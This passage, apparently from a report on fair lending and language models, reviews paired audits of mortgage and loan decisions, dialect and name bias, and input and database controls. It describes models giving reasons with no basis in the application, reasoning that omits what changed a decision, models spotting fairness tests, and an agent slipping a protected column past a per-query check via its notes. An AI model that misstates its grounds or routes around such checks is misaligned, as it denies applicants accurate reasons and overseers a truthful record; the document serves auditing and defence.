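Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination doesn't cover this case, because a false association isn't useful to the firm. Datta and colleagues' definition covers it, because it is based on association and influence. A lender whose inference specification uses the first definition should add the second before applying the specification to a language model.

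Free text also makes it harder to remove clues to protected characteristics, because they are not in separate columns that the lender could delete. A letter may contain the applicant's name, a church, a school or a home town, and its grammar may reveal a dialect.

Language models make paired testing easier. An auditor can change only the name or the neighbourhood in an application and run both versions through the model. The test doesn't require anyone to know or estimate a real applicant's race.

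### A mortgage audit that leaves out race

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) reported a paired test based on real mortgage applications. The researchers used federal records of applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas turned down in 2023. Each application came from a census tract where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers matched each tract with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area, with a similar income relative to that area. They then made a second version of each application with the white tract's figures.

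The two versions in each of the 8,373 pairs had the same income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, and neither mentioned the applicant's race. Four small open models approved or denied each version. When a model denied one, it also chose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to regulators.

Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract versions of the applications significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions. A version of Llama adapted for finance showed significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B showed them in 11. Mistral-7B showed small but significant gaps in two.

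The researchers also tried instructions against bias. In one, they told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and base its decision only on the applicant's finances. In another, they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that using those demographics would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No extra instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
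|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. Telling Qwen to be fair and comply with ECOA raised its gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. But the researchers used the same generic chat format for every model instead of the format each was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. The results give good reason not to assume that an instruction works, but they don't reliably show how well one would work in a finished product.

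The audit has two other limits. The application gave the tract's minority share in a labelled field, so the models didn't have to infer it, and a lender could have deleted it. The federal records also lack credit scores, savings and employment history, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood as a result.

### The reasons for a refusal

Some differences appeared only in the reasons given for denials. An audit of Mistral's decisions alone would have found almost no differences. But when Mistral denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic tract in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the other. It cited "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the rest.

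Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the applications. The finance model cited credit history significantly more often for minority-tract versions in 7 of the 15 combinations, although the applications contained no credit history. In the New York comparison of Hispanic and white tracts, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral in 39.7% of Hispanic-tract denials and 25.4% of white-tract denials, even though the loan-to-value ratios were identical.

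The additional reasons seem to come mostly from the models, rather than from habits they had absorbed from real lenders. The researchers compared the models' reasons with those the lender had given for each application. On a scale from 0 (no reasons in common) to 1 (identical reasons), the average overlap was between 0.21 and 0.40. For three of the models, the overlap was usually slightly lower for the minority-tract version, which was the one the lender had seen.

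Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. An applicant who receives the reason "other" has nothing to correct or dispute.

The instructions often made this problem worse. Without an instruction, the four models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority-tract versions in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. With the ECOA instruction, they did so in 35. When told to ignore the neighbourhood, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of its 15 combinations. The same instruction halved its gap in denial rates, so a lender that checked only decisions would have judged the instruction a success.

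### Dialect and names

Dialect is harder to remove from an application than a census tract's minority share. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits, such as laziness, even when both texts meant the same thing. Larger models and training on human feedback, which are common remedies for open racism, did little to reduce this prejudice.

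Those models are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The difference grew when a model rated both versions together, though not consistently in other Llama models. It was larger still when the researchers named the dialects.

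Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions the same scores. This reduced the difference for some traits, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings, which are what a lender gets when it asks a model to rank a batch of applications. The study had models rate tweets for traits such as politeness, so its results may not apply to credit decisions.

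Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found smaller effects, in varying directions, when they gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A separate language model suggested attributes that might affect decisions and wrote versions of the applications with and without each one. Three models were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. Either preference could act as a proxy for national origin. But five models favoured women by about 2 points, and two favoured minority applicants by 2 to 6 points.

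The direction of bias can also change when a developer releases a new model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of résumés with different names. The bias reversed between model generations, and only one model favoured white-sounding names. After a supplier updates its model, a lender therefore can't rely on an earlier audit, even to know which group is at a disadvantage.

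### When the audit affects the result

How an auditor phrases the request can also affect the findings. In Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In September, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026). They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each request asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants, and only names indicated race and sex.

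The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the main test, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the difference in the aid study. Being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A lender that uses a model to rank applications should at least shuffle them before the model sees them.

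Vohra and Ravikiran also found that an obvious audit can be uninformative. The models ranked applications as ties every time when only the name differed, and also when only a hobby or a neighbourhood without racial significance differed. When later asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applicants of varying quality, which made the comparison less obvious.

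The researchers' own study nearly produced a false finding. Changing the wording of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but in that part of the study the researchers had attached the Black and white names to different applications. When they compared ratings for comparable applications, the effect almost disappeared.

An auditor also needs to know how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the application has changed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of clinical decisions in which this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. If changing the applicant's name changes 10% of decisions, that may be no more than the model's usual variation. Such variation is unlikely to explain the mortgage results, because Agarwal and colleagues chose settings that made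 each model's output repeatable.

The two lending audits differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The mortgage audit used older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, incomplete applications and a stated minority share. The September study used much newer models, fuller credit files and names. Its result is encouraging for names, but it doesn't show that the newer models would be unaffected by a neighbourhood's racial make-up or an applicant's dialect. It also doesn't rule out a small penalty in lending rankings.

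### Controls at run time

A lender that can't retrain a language model can still control what the model receives and what it is allowed to do. Suppose an applicant's file contains her name, the minority share of her census tract, and a letter in African American English that explains a missed payment and mentions her church. The table compares three controls.

| Clue | Delete revealing fields | Rewrite the letter in standard English | Block listed database columns |
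|---|---|---|---|
| Tract's minority share | Removed | Remains | Blocked if listed |
| Name | Removed, except from the letter | Remains | Blocked if listed, except in the letter |
| Dialect | Remains | Removed | Remains, unless the list bars the whole letter |
| Church | Remains | Probably remains | Remains, unless the list bars the whole letter |

Instructing a language model not to infer protected characteristics doesn't remove the clues to them from an application. Developers' own rules don't remove these clues either, since they mainly govern how customers use a model and how it should respond. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from classifying people by their personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes, and require human review of high-stakes decisions about credit and insurance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January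 2026, bars them from helping a business discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics.

Both documents leave gaps for a lender. When a lender uploads an applicant's file, the applicant isn't the model's user, so the Anthropic rule may not directly protect her. The OpenAI rule clearly covers a customer who asks the model to guess someone's ethnicity, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that guesses unprompted. Neither document sets a measurable limit on how much an inference may affect a decision. Both companies revise their rules, so a lender should check the current versions.

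Deleting fields is easy, and in the mortgage audit it would have closed the gap, because the two versions differed only in two facts about the tract. It works less well if other clues remain. A model may have learned the racial make-up of a neighbourhood in training and need only the address to infer it. Young and Matthews cite research on nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed identity after identifying details were removed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses filtering inputs before they reach a model, but warns that sensitive information can be inferred from data that don't seem sensitive.

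A second language model could paraphrase every letter in plain standard English before the first model reads it. A perfect paraphrase would keep the applicant's dialect from affecting the decision. But the second model reads the original, so its own biases could affect the paraphrase. For example, it might make an explanation sound like an excuse. Someone would have to compare a sample of paraphrases with the originals to check for such changes.

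A stricter option is to have the model extract a short approved list of facts from the letter, such as the cause of the missed payment and whether the applicant has since found work, and pass only those to a conventional credit model. The lender could test the extraction by submitting the same letter in two dialects and checking that the facts match. Any relevant information that isn't on the list is lost. Sharma describes a similar compromise for a numerical input, in which a lender caps the recorded length of credit histories so that they reveal less about age but remain useful.

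### Rules that a database can enforce

A lender can also enforce some limits outside the language model. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a system that adds a firm's rules to each database query, so that the database checks them as it runs the query. This matters for AI agents because they write and run queries themselves. In tests on five database systems, the checks added almost no time.

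In the paper's credit example, a language model periodically examines column names and sample values and keeps a list of protected columns. The list can include columns with indirect names, such as "zip_cluster". Whenever an agent tries to record a credit decision, the database checks which columns the query uses and cancels it if any are on the list. The language model can make mistakes in compiling the list, but once a column is on it, nothing in the agent's instructions can override the check. (Summers attributes the underlying ban to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it comes from ECOA.)

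The system covers only single queries. An agent could read the zip cluster in one query, write "risky area" in its working notes, and record a refusal with a second query. The second query would pass because it uses no protected column. A rule that covered everything the agent had read would catch this, but it would also block decisions that did not use the zip cluster.

The applicant's letter is a harder problem. If the letter isn't on the list, the database records that the decision used it, but not whether the model relied on the explanation for the missed payment or on a guess about the applicant's race.

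The same kind of system could block some refusals made for unfounded reasons. Summers shows how a database can reject an expense claim that doesn't come from a real receipt. A lender could adapt this rule to block any refusal that cites credit history unless the decision drew on a credit report. In the mortgage audit, this rule would have blocked every refusal that cited credit history, because the applications contained no credit reports.

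### An inference that nobody asked for

An agent may also infer something that has no role in its task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that services loans for an Indian finance company. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes which accounts to freeze or send to collections. The company has no record of customers' sex, but while choosing the tone for a reminder, the agent infers from a name and address that the customer is probably a woman in a small town.

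Darapaneni and colleagues argue that inferring a customer's sex is itself a use of her personal data. She agreed to let the company use her data to service her loan, which doesn't obviously include guessing her sex. They conclude that the inference is unlawful under India's data protection law even if it never affects how the company treats her. No regulator or court has tested this argument, though European rules on purpose and inferred data could support a similar one.

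If the argument is right, an inference about a protected characteristic needs permission, and a company can't treat silence as consent. But it is hard to decide when an inference has occurred, because a language model that reads a woman's name will almost inevitably process some associations with women. The rule is easier to apply to inferences that the model writes down, stores or acts on.

Under this approach, the company would have three duties:

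- to know what its agent infers, which means keeping and reading the agent's written reasoning;
- to prevent inferences that serve no purpose, for example by removing the names or by blocking any action whose stated grounds include sex;
- to let customers correct or erase inferences that the agent has stored.

The book demonstrates an audit on 6,000 invented accounts. At equal risk, the agent proposed freezing an account or taking other adverse action 6 percentage points more often if it had inferred that the customer was a woman. This disparity was deliberately built into the data, so the result shows only that the audit can find it. The agent had guessed the sex of 902 customers wrongly, and 314 of them faced adverse action. A man can lose access to his account because the agent took him for a woman, and an audit based only on customers' actual sex could miss this. The company should compare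 outcomes by both actual and inferred sex.

In the example, an employee reviews about 300 of the agent's proposals in an eight-hour day, or roughly one every minute and a half. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the company is still responsible when the employee approves a proposal, and that it should stop the inference before it reaches the proposal.

### Inferences that leave no record

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning mentions the inference. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for attributes that changed a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to otherwise identical loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one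 pair of applications, its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one and acceptable in the other.

A rule that blocks actions based on religion would have allowed both decisions, because the stated reason was debt. Database rules have the same weakness, since both versions used the same columns.

Looking inside the model is of limited help. Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to the open model Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.1% and 27.3%. They also compared the numbers the model computes internally for each application. The average difference between the two groups grew through nearly all of the model's 48 layers and almost vanished in the last one. The difference was much smaller when both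 names in a pair were typical of the same race.

The researchers then multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's middle layers while it processed applications with white names. Almost all 32 approvals in this test became refusals. The reverse change, applied to refused applicants with Black names, had little effect. Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite asymmetry, and Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable results. The researchers also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, but found no component that corresponded to race.

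These results show that Gemma contained race-related information that could affect its decisions, but they don't show that it did so in normal use. In Datta and colleagues' terms, there was association without noticeable influence. Forbidding any internal trace of race would probably rule out every capable language model, because ordinary text contains so many associations between names and race. Forbidding race from affecting decisions or reasons is more practical, although a lender would have to check compliance again after retraining or changing the model.

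Paired tests are the most useful check here because they don't depend on any record of the inference. A lender could regularly change the name, neighbourhood or dialect in a sample of real applications and compare the decisions and reasons given for each version. These tests can find only the effects of clues that someone thinks to change. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues reduces this problem by suggesting clues itself. When the researchers gave a model hidden biases, the search detected 85% of them.
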